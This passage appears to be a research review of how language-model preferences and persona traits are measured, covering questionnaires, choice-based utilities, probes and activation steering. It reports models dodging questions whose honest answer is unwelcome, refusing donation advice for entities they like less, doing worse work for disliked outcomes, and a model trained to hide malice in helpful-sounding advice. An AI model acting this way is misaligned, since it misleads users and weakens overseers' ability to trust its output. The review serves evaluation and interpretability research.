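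Reuse also worked when the change was milder. Gains learned from two versions of the prompt were still useful in four of six pairs when only the worked examples were replaced. In a separate study of 16 attributes, gains learned with the persona in one country improved predictions for other countries in all five models tested, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, nearly as much as refitting did.

When reuse fails, a moderate amount of new data can replace it. The flexible version of reuse usually did better than updating the gains when there were eight questions per attribute, but updating did better in all 12 settings when there were 64. Pulling the new estimates towards the reused pattern worked no better than pulling them towards one common multiplier, which again suggests that the reused details added little.

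### Why similar patterns can predict badly

After Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average gain, the correlations between the gains for the old and reworded prompts were between 0.15 and 0.63. The uncentred correlations, which don't subtract the average, had been 0.97 to 0.99 before any test.

They illustrate what happened with a small example in which two attributes have gains of 1.1 and 0.9 under one prompt and 0.9 and 1.1 under another. The uncentred correlation is 0.98 because all four numbers are close to 1, but the differences between the attributes are exactly reversed. If both effects were 1 to begin with, using the first prompt's gains to predict the effects under the second gives a mean squared error of 0.040, even with the best overall multiplier. Using a gain of 1 for both attributes gives 0.010.

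This matters for any claim of invariance based on similar loadings, because Tucker's congruence coefficient is also uncentred. The analyst should also report the centred correlation and test the prediction directly. The shared mean is still informative, since a single multiplier accounted for most of the predictable variation. But it supports only the weaker claim that the new context changes the effects in roughly the same proportion, not that the finer pattern stays the same.

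Zhou and colleagues tested persona effects, which they measured by subtracting one persona's answer from another's. The subtraction cancels the core utility $m_i$ of the additive model and leaves only the difference between the two context effects. If every persona were equally reluctant to write a threatening letter, for example, all the effects for that item would be zero. The 40 failed transfers are therefore evidence about the part of a model's choices that depends on the persona, and the model could still have a large core.

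Gilg and colleagues ran 16 conditions on the same 500 tasks, so their data would allow the missing test. An analyst could average the utilities from 15 conditions, use that average to predict the utilities in the sixteenth, and check whether it predicts better than the utilities from the condition with the most similar prompt. The analyst should report the evil persona separately, since good scores on the other 15 conditions could easily hide a failure there in the overall average.

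## Do estimated factors and utilities predict behaviour outside the test?

A measurement is *reliable* if it gives the same result when repeated, and *valid*, as used here, if the result tells us something about the model's conduct. If a model agrees with "I keep my replies short" in thirty separate conversations, its answer is reliable, but it isn't valid if the model's replies are in fact long. Predicting choices under a new prompt or persona doesn't establish validity, because the model is still answering the same kind of question. A valid measure should also predict what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

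To check whether test scores predict behaviour outside the test, researchers correlate them with a *criterion*, a separate measure of that behaviour. The criterion also contains errors, so Spearman's correction for noise applies here too. If the scores have a reliability of 0.994 and the criterion has one of 0.31, the observed correlation has a ceiling of 0.56. The correction divides the observed correlation by this ceiling, so 0.40 becomes 0.71, which is substantial. A correlation of 0.05 becomes only 0.09, so the criterion's low reliability does little to explain a result that close to zero.

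### A questionnaire written for language models

*The Personality Illusion* reports that models' self-reported traits don't reliably predict their behaviour. Assigning a persona changed the self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what the models did. One possible reason is that personality questionnaires written for people ask about things, such as liking parties, that may have no bearing on what a chatbot does.

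Contreras tested this explanation by writing items about things language models do, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and hedging. His 25 models rated 240 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". He also wrote 60 scenarios.

His five factors use 100 of the 240 statements. *Responsiveness* covers adapting to the user and engaging warmly, and *deference* covers staying within the request and withholding judgment. *Guardedness* covers caution and refusal, *boldness* covers giving original and opinionated answers, and *verbosity* covers adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

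The questionnaire's five factors recur from run to run, but they are an incomplete description of how the models answer. Results on the usual internal checks were excellent. The factors were highly congruent between the two halves of the runs, Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the models' factor scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more. But the factors fitted the remaining correlations between items badly. The comparative fit index was 0.528 when each item could load on only one factor and 0.646 when items could load on all five, well below the usual threshold of 0.90. Contreras points out that this index tends to fall as the number of items per factor grows, and a version with only 30 items reached 0.813.

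### Self-reports compared with behaviour

To measure behaviour outside the test, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. One request, for restaurant recommendations, invites strong opinions without requiring them. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five factors. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every reply except those from their own company's models.

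The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the first for unreliability.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
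| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| *Average* | *0.09* | *0.13* | *0.51* | |

People and model judges agreed fairly well, so the models behave differently in ways that observers can see. The models' self-reports mostly did not reflect these differences. Guardedness is the clearest example because people's ratings of it were the most reliable, at 0.62. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

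Verbosity is a partial exception. Its corrected correlation is 0.71, but this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the observed 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and dividing both ends by the ceiling of 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, a range that includes both no correlation and a perfect one. The self-reports also barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). A separate analysis calculated the correlation within each of the 20 requests and found a small but statistically clear link for verbosity, averaging 0.22.

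The models' self-reports did not even agree with each other across question formats. In each of the 60 scenarios, the model read about a user's request and chose which of four replies it would be most likely to give. Contreras compared the models' scores on these scenarios with their ratings of statements about the same tendencies, and the correlations averaged −0.067. The way he grouped the items may partly explain this, since each tendency had only five scenarios and the factor analysis had split up many of the original groups. But the result suggests that changing the question format is enough to reorder the models.

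Every model described itself as low in deference, scoring below 2 out of 5, and correlations between models can't show whether that description is accurate. Contreras's results are therefore strong evidence against using questionnaires to rank models, but weaker evidence about what any one model consistently prefers.

### Why model judges agreed with the self-reports

On responsiveness, the broad factor that resembles a description of a good assistant, the self-reports correlated much more strongly with the model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18). Contreras suggests that training may give models a common standard of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would influence both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The length, formatting and exclamation marks in the replies don't explain the match with the model judges, since the correlation rose to 0.67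 when he controlled for them.

People rated far fewer replies than the judges did, so noise in their ratings accounts for some of the gap. Contreras also checked whether a single trait could produce all three correlations. Suppose the self-reports, the judges' ratings and people's ratings load on that trait at $a$, $b$ and $c$, none of them negative. The correlation between self-reports and people is then $ac$, and the other two are $ab$ and $bc$. Since $b^2$ can't exceed 1,

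$$ac \;\ge\; ab^2c = (ab)(bc)$$

The correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.3, but it was 0.18. Random error in people's ratings doesn't explain the shortfall, because it lowers $c$, which shrinks the expected and observed correlations in the same proportion.

Chance might explain the shortfall, however, because with 25 models its confidence interval includes zero. Comparing 0.53 with 0.18 gives a p-value of 0.042, which wouldn't be significant after correcting for the five factors tested. The shared standard is plausible, but testing it requires a larger sample. Until then, researchers shouldn't treat agreement between a model's self-report and a model judge as proof that the self-report is valid.

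### Was the behaviour test fair?

Contreras used only twenty requests, adapted from a pool he had written before he knew what the five factors would be. The requests about guardedness invited degrees of caution rather than outright refusal, although refusal is a large part of that factor. Most of the ratings on each factor also came from requests aimed at a different factor.

Using only the four requests aimed at each factor changed the individual correlations but not their average, which was 0.01. The correlation for guardedness rose from −0.14 to 0.35, and the one for responsiveness fell from 0.18 to −0.42. People's ratings of responsiveness had a reliability of about zero on those four requests, so the −0.42 means very little. The guardedness result is more interesting, and a larger set of well-aimed requests might confirm it. Testing more models would also help. Contreras estimates that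 reliably confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

General questionnaires don't predict specific behaviour well in people either. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) cite research in which broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular behaviour at more than about 0.20, while a person's stated intention to do it correlates at about 0.47. They therefore asked 11 models about their intentions in specific tasks, including a risky card game and a test of whether the model goes along with a mistaken majority. For each model, they varied settings such as temperature and system prompt, and correlated its stated intentions and attitudes with its behaviour.

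When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 over three of the four tasks, close to the human figure. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. But a model can see its earlier answers in the same conversation and may act in line with them. When the researchers used separate conversations, the correlation largely disappeared for the task that measured going along with others. It remained in tasks where the model's behaviour was more stable, such as a test of implicit bias. On that test the relationship was negative: the more firmly a model stated that it would avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

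### Offering models what they prefer

Utilities fitted to choices don't depend on a model's ability to describe itself, so they might predict behaviour better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. Seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, chose between paired outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian utility to every outcome, separately for each model and area. Within any one religion, country or species, the utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

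The researchers then told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the judges chose its entry. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. For GPT-5.4 mini, saving 60 giant pandas was near the top and saving one cockroach was near the bottom. The entries were persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the entries in pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

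The same set-up also tested three other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won by the changed version, excluding ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| An added plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" instead of "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

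The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. The preferred outcome didn't clearly improve the work in any of them. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference, and highly preferred outcomes didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome. The interval extends to 53.6%, so a small effect is still possible, but it would be tiny compared with the effect of the plea.

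The win rate didn't rise steadily with larger differences in utility either. The tenth of comparisons with the largest differences stood out, at 57.3%. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, this exception came entirely from the policies, and seems to reflect worse work for policies the model dislikes rather than better work for those it likes. The harmful outcomes had a similar effect. Aversions may therefore affect a model's work more than attractions do, though one group out of ten is weak evidence.

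### Would a real preference show up as effort?

The study concludes that preferences measured this way don't act as incentives, and that apparently misaligned ones are "not necessarily a safety concern". The first conclusion fits the data well, at least for these models and tasks. The second is less well supported, because a preference can affect what a model chooses or recommends without affecting how well it writes.

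The promised outcomes may also not have worked as rewards, because the model never sees the pandas saved and may not believe in the sponsor. One reader of the forum post raised this objection. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. But the change in their work may not show that they believed the prompts. Training against harmful requests could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions bioweapons, even if it doesn't believe that anyone will build them.

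The wording may have mattered too. In the essay prompt, the outcome came before an instruction to "focus solely on the essay topic", while the plea for effort came after it. A model that follows instructions well might ignore the outcome. But the harmful outcomes came before the same instruction and still had an effect, so this can't be the whole explanation.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that how well preferences predict behaviour depends on the type of behaviour. The researchers had five models compare 72 entities a user might donate to, then measured the models' behaviour in separate conversations. The models' preferences matched their donation advice almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is only modest evidence, because "which do you prefer?" and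 "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The models' refusals are better evidence. All five refused to give donation advice more often when it involved entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, even though nothing in the prompts told them to act on their preferences.

Preferences, however, predicted performance only weakly, if at all. When correct answers on a reading test would earn money for an entity, two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. Slama and colleagues found no effect on harder tasks that required the models to use tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training models to be helpful may push them to do well whoever benefits.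 If so, a model's effort is a poor guide to its preferences.

### Choices that the model has to carry out

A model's choice between two tasks is closer to actual behaviour than its description of itself, especially if it then has to do the task it chose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models such choices in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then did the version it chose. Models usually preferred the shorter version more strongly for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models. A simple habit of choosing the shorter option probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would affect both kinds of task equally.

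In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues estimate this effect at 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. If two questions were otherwise alike, the model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time. A questionnaire could easily miss this preference, because few assistants are likely to say they avoid unwelcome truths.

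This is good evidence that preferences between tasks can guide what a model does, and it makes utilities fitted to such choices more credible than questionnaire scores. However, the models had little at stake, because they started each trial afresh and a long word-sorting task had no later consequences for them.

Preferences estimated from one kind of choice don't always predict another kind either. Abels and colleagues used models' answers to direct preference tests to predict what the models would do in the final round of their games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with. Errors about the partner's money and the environment varied with the game and the model. Short-sighted planning can't explain the mismatch, because the final round leaves no later moves to plan for, so the models seem to have weighed their own payoff differently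 when they were playing.

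## Do behavioural preference factors match directions inside the model?

Ratings, choices and replies are outputs, but with an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers the network computes while producing them. Many sets of factors fit the same choices equally well, so finding one set inside the network would be a good reason to prefer it.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Gemma-3-27B each list has 5,376 entries, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of changes to the coordinates.

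### Probes and steering

A *linear probe* looks for a direction along which some quantity, such as utility, increases. It predicts the utility of task $i$ from a weighted sum of the activations $x_i$:

$$\hat\mu_i = w^\top x_i + b$$

The weights $w$ define the direction. With 5,376 weights and 4,000 tasks, a probe can almost always fit any list of utilities exactly, even a random one. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on tasks left out of its training.

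A probe that passes this test may still be measuring something other than a preference. The Assistant dislikes harmful requests, so a probe that detects harm will predict the Assistant's utilities fairly well, even if the network represents harm only as a topic. Gilg and colleagues distinguish descriptive representations from evaluative ones. Representing an ice cream as cold is descriptive, while representing it as good is evaluative.

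They look for three signs of an evaluative direction. The probe should predict utilities on topics missing from its training data. Its score for a task should change when the model's preference changes and the task doesn't. And steering along the direction, by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations, should change what the model chooses:

$$x \leftarrow x + c\,n\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $n$ is the typical length of the activation vectors and $c$ sets the strength of the push.

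A direction could pass all three tests even if the model has no preference core. The tests check whether the direction tracks the model's preferences in each context, and those preferences may differ completely between contexts.

### The preference vector

Gilg and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They took the activations from prompts that contained a single task, at the marker that closes the user's message or just after it. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by detecting which of two options the model was about to pick. These are its correlations with utilities from a separate round of choices:

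| Model | New tasks | New tasks on an unseen topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe trained on a text encoder's output did worse in both models, and the gap was wider for unseen topics. The direction also depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. When the team left out one of the five source datasets and refitted everything, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original.

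To test whether the probe's scores follow changes in preference, the team added sentences such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the named subject, the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. The correlation was still 0.86 when the prompt and the type of task favoured opposite choices, as with a maths problem about cheese for a model told to hate cheese. Another test used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether the last sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for something. The task about that thing had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

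The evil persona provides a harder test. The team took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, and put a reply that fulfilled the request into the conversation. They then compared the average scores at the end of the reply. A negative number in this table means that the harmful version scored lower:

| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
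| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The encoder processed the same conversations, including the persona prompt, so the text alone doesn't easily explain the change of sign in Gemma. Adding a persona prompt isn't enough to cause this change, since the Aura persona reduced the difference without reversing it.

However, this reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil persona shrank the difference between harmful and harmless tasks but didn't reverse it. The encoder's ratings of true and false statements also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie, although an encoder has no persona to adopt. A change of sign therefore doesn't prove that there is an evaluative representation, and the comparison with the encoder matters more than the reversal.

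### Changing choices by steering

On Gemma, the team pushed the activations of one task's tokens along the direction and those of the other task's tokens the opposite way. At layer 23, with a push of 6% of the typical activation length, the model chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. Pushing along a random direction had no effect. The team chose which range of strengths to show after seeing the results, but the effect is so large that this hardly matters.

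Pushing only one task's activations had a weaker effect. When both tasks were harmless, a negative push could stop the model from choosing a task at all, while a positive push made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise their value.

The same direction, fitted only to the Assistant, controlled the choices of the other six personas almost as well. On average, a task's chance of being chosen rose from about 5% with a negative push to 95% with a positive one. The team could even steer the evil persona towards harmless tasks that it is prompted to despise. This is good evidence that the direction does not merely make the model follow its persona prompt more closely, because following that prompt would favour the harmful task whichever task the team pushed.

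A further experiment looked at where the model stores its choice after processing both tasks. The team copied activations from the marker at the end of the user's message into a second run that showed the same tasks in the opposite order. Copying them at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of cases. On a smaller set where the reversal rate was about 84%, replacing both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones reduced it to about 31%. The activations at the marker therefore partly encode a position, such as "the one in slot B", and partly encode information that depends on the tasks. The model has to settle on a position before it can write its answer, so encoding one isn't necessarily a sign of position bias.

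### Opposite preferences along the same direction

The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's. But when Gilg and colleagues applied the Assistant's probe to activations recorded under the evil prompt, the probe's scores correlated at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities.

If the probe had simply reproduced the Assistant's preferences whatever the persona, the second correlation should also have been negative. It's worth checking whether the probe's errors could explain the difference. Suppose each task had one fixed score, the same under both personas, that correlated at 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities. The highest correlation it could have with the evil persona's utilities is

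$$(0.867)(-0.146) + \sqrt{(1-0.867^2)(1-0.146^2)} = 0.37$$

So +0.243 is possible in principle, but only if the probe's errors about the Assistant correlate at 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's utilities that is unrelated to the Assistant's. It is hard to see why a probe trained only on the Assistant would make such errors. More likely, the scores change with the persona, as they did for the harmful replies.

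The two personas therefore seem to partly share a way of representing preferences, without sharing the preferences themselves. Knowing the shared part may make it possible to read or change either persona's preferences, but the personas could still disagree about every choice, so it doesn't reveal any preference they have in common.

Open-ended conversations show the same pattern. When the evil persona was steered in the positive direction on questions about itself, a judge rated its answers as more evil, with the average rising from 3.1 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. Positive steering therefore doesn't add fixed content, such as cruelty or kindness.

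The sharing is also quite weak for the evil persona, where the Assistant's probe has a correlation of 0.243 with the persona's utilities and so explains only about 6% of their variance. Across all 42 ways of training on one persona and testing on another, the average correlation was about 0.44, or 19% of the variance. In every case, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the two personas' utilities. A probe's accuracy on its training persona was a poor guide to its accuracy on the others. Of all the probes, the slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, while the contrarian's was the least accurate on its own and the most accurate on the others.

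### Is there a common preference underneath?

When a probe is trained on one persona and applied to another, such as from the mathematician to the slacker, its predictions tend to match the training persona's preferences more closely. Gilg and colleagues examined 30 pairs in which neither persona was the Assistant. On average, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of its training persona and at 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to.

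The team then looked for a single agent beneath the personas, the "shoggoth" that Marks and colleagues describe. If every persona were a mask over something like the Assistant, the part of the predictions that neither the training persona nor the target persona explains should resemble the Assistant's preferences. This remainder did resemble them to some extent, but it resembled the mathematician's slightly more, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much. The team concluded that there was no clear attractor of this kind.

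This is reasonable evidence against a hidden Assistant, but weaker evidence against a preference core, because an agent beneath the personas could have preferences that don't resemble the Assistant's in particular. A component shared by most personas would also make the unexplained part resemble several of them about equally, which is roughly what the team found. The resemblance was negative only for the evil persona, so such a component would probably not extend to every persona.

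Controlling for the target persona's utilities can't exclude a modest general sense of which tasks are good, shared across personas. Gilg and colleagues argue that their controls do rule this out, because the target persona's utilities would already account for it, but that holds only if one persona's utilities measure the shared component well. Suppose the component makes up 20% of the variance in every persona's utilities, so that any two correlate at 0.2. A probe that measured only this component would correlate with each persona at 0.45, and controlling for the target persona would reduce its correlation with the training persona only to 0.41. However, a modest shared component wouldn't explain why the predictions lean so much more towards the training persona than towards the Assistant.

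The seven probes also point in very different directions, which looks like another sign of separate preferences. The average cosine between their weights is 0.09, and the highest, between the strategist and the mathematician, is 0.31. Both are above the 0.01 or so typical of random directions, but still low.

Weights can differ without the scores differing, however. If two coordinates of the activations always have the same value, a probe that uses only one and a probe that uses only the other have a cosine of zero and give identical scores. In general, the correlation between the scores of two probes is

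$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the cosine only if all the coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which is not true of real networks. How well a probe predicts another persona's utilities is therefore better evidence of sharing than the angle between the weights.

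### Several directions predict the same choices

Rotational indeterminacy has a rough counterpart inside the network. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well as the original on familiar topics, but accuracy on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. Testing on new topics therefore distinguishes the original direction from the later ones, whereas rotated factors all fit the data equally well.

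More than one direction inside the model predicts the preferences of new personas. Across about 20 persona prompts, the second direction predicted the personas' utilities nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third direction worked for personas with positive interests (0.50) but much less well for those whose prompts reversed the usual preferences (0.16). The shifts between personas therefore involve at least two dimensions.

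Steering shows that the preference vector can control Gemma's choices, but they don't normally depend on it alone. When the team deleted the vector from the activations of every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, even at layer 23, where steering worked best. Deleting a random direction changed more of them, between 4% and 25%. The team thinks the most likely explanation is that many other directions carry the information needed for the choice. They also mention that deleting a single direction may be too small a change to matter, but that doesn't explain why deleting a random one had a larger effect.

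### Where the result doesn't carry over

Steering moved Qwen-3.5-122B's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate at the layer tested (0.946 compared with 0.874). Much stronger steering didn't help. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will change a model's choices. The test used only ten pairs of tasks, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's. Steering may have been weaker in Qwen because it sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. Other research has found single-direction steering less effective in such models.

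Probes showed almost no transfer between the Assistant and a persona created by training. After training on 1,485 examples to be a sadist, Qwen chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. For comparison, personas created by prompting Gemma typically gave correlations of 0.4 to 0.7.

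The study doesn't report how strongly the sadist's utilities correlated with the Assistant's. The sadist ranked topics in roughly the reverse order, so the correlation was probably negative, and a probe that reproduced the Assistant's preferences might score even lower than −0.10. Still, the sadist is the clearest case of a new persona that doesn't seem to use the Assistant's direction.

Training doesn't always have this effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the original model's probe predicted preferences better than the original model's utilities did for all 11 trained characters, including one trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice. The team picked the best layer for each character, which makes the probe look somewhat better than it is.

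The kind of training may explain the difference. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe to score claims the figure would have believed, such as that the aether transmits light. The models asserted these claims, but their scores barely moved towards those of true statements, and the models often backed down when challenged. Training that produced emergent misalignment moved the scores much further, and those models defended their false claims about half the time. Half of the sadist's training examples came from research on emergent misalignment, so its training may have changed the network's representations more deeply than ordinary character training does.

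### Preference, agreement or truth?

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the team trained it only on preferences between tasks. The two groups' average scores were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. The direction may therefore represent something broader than preference.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that models have an internal direction that matches the preferences they express. They asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and ran PCA on the activations just before the answer. The first component explained 26.3% of the variance, and its scores correlated at 0.892 with the model's decisions. No other component correlated with the decisions at more than 0.3.

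Lu and colleagues call this component the valence-assent axis, because it also seems to govern judgments of fact. When the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet, scores on the axis correlated at 0.995 with scores on an axis fitted to that task. Steering the model along the valence-assent axis changed whether it called news headlines positive or negative, and which word it picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but didn't affect its choice between "apple" and "banana". When the model was allowed to reason before answering, steering could also change the reasoning. For example, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" in support of the claim that "ice" comes before "house".

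The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because if true and false statements form two well-separated groups, any two directions that separate them will give highly correlated scores. In the task used to define the axis, "A" always meant "support", so a habit of choosing "A" could also have contributed. That habit can't fully explain the result, because a version with ratings from 0 to 9 gave a similar component and steering worked on tasks with other labels. Similar effects appeared in all eight models tested.

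The "assent" part of the axis's name raises a problem for a preference core, because an internal tendency to say yes would produce acquiescence in a questionnaire. If a factor from agreement ratings matched this axis, the match would confirm that the factor is real but wouldn't show whether it reflects values or a habit of agreeing. The preference vector is less exposed to this problem because its training data were balanced choices between tasks, not answers of "agree" or "support". Lu and colleagues didn't vary the persona, so their results don't show whether the axis works the same way for every character.

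### Directions that change with the context

A direction fitted in one context may not represent the same thing in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, and included examples from a conversation in which the user declares "opposite day" so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which answer the model was supposed to give.

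They then replayed a conversation in which a model makes increasingly grand claims about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras had fallen from 78% to 0%, and the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect, so the role the model plays seems to matter more than the subject.

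The effect of steering could also reverse. Steering that made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras in an empty conversation made it say "no" more often after the long one. This didn't happen in the equivalent test with a conversation about consciousness, so success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

These results look like those of Gilg and colleagues, who also used Gemma-3-27B. But while a truth probe has failed if its scores reverse, because the truth about chakras doesn't depend on the conversation, a preference probe's scores should reverse if the model's preferences do. To find out whether the preferences reversed, the researcher needs a separate measure of them in the new context, which is why Gilg and colleagues refitted the utilities for each persona. A probe can't replace that measurement until someone has checked the probe in a similar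 context.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) reports a related problem with *trait vectors*. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract the average activations in the second condition from those in the first. *The Assistant Axis* did this for 240 traits. Researchers usually use the Assistant persona, but the 2026 paper repeated the method under other personas and found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed. The changes were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how well probes and steering worked.

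By contrast, trait vectors seem fairly stable during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and found them informative across checkpoints and later stages of training. The two findings are compatible because a direction can persist through training and still work differently depending on the character. Stability across characters is the relevant evidence for a core.

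### A test that would link a factor to a direction

The preference vector corresponds to total utility, which combines every reason a persona has for liking a task. A behavioural factor is only one of those reasons. To match a factor to a direction, a researcher has to show that the direction accounts for that factor's effect on choices and not for the effects of other factors.

For a shared axis such as harm, the single-factor model gives a numerical prediction. In Gemma, the evil persona's gap between harmful and harmless replies was about −0.25 times the Assistant's. If harm is a single factor that the preference vector reflects, the evil persona's factor score should also be about −0.25 times the Assistant's when both are estimated from choices alone in a common unit. The two ratios should also match for personas that weren't used to find the direction.

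Testing for a core requires a different method, because a core contributes equally to a task's utility in every context. The researcher could average the utilities over several personas and train a probe to predict that average from activations recorded under any of them. Using several personas should help, since Gilg and colleagues found that training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation for an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

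The decisive test is to delete the direction and measure every persona's utilities again, including those of personas left out of the training. Predicting the average accurately wouldn't be enough, because the average depends only on the task and a text encoder might predict it too. If the direction carries the core, deleting it should make the personas' preferences less alike, while each persona still chooses consistently by its own standards. Deleting random directions shouldn't have this effect. Since little changed when the team deleted the preference vector from Gemma, the researcher would probably have to delete several directions at once and compare the result with deleting the same number of random ones.
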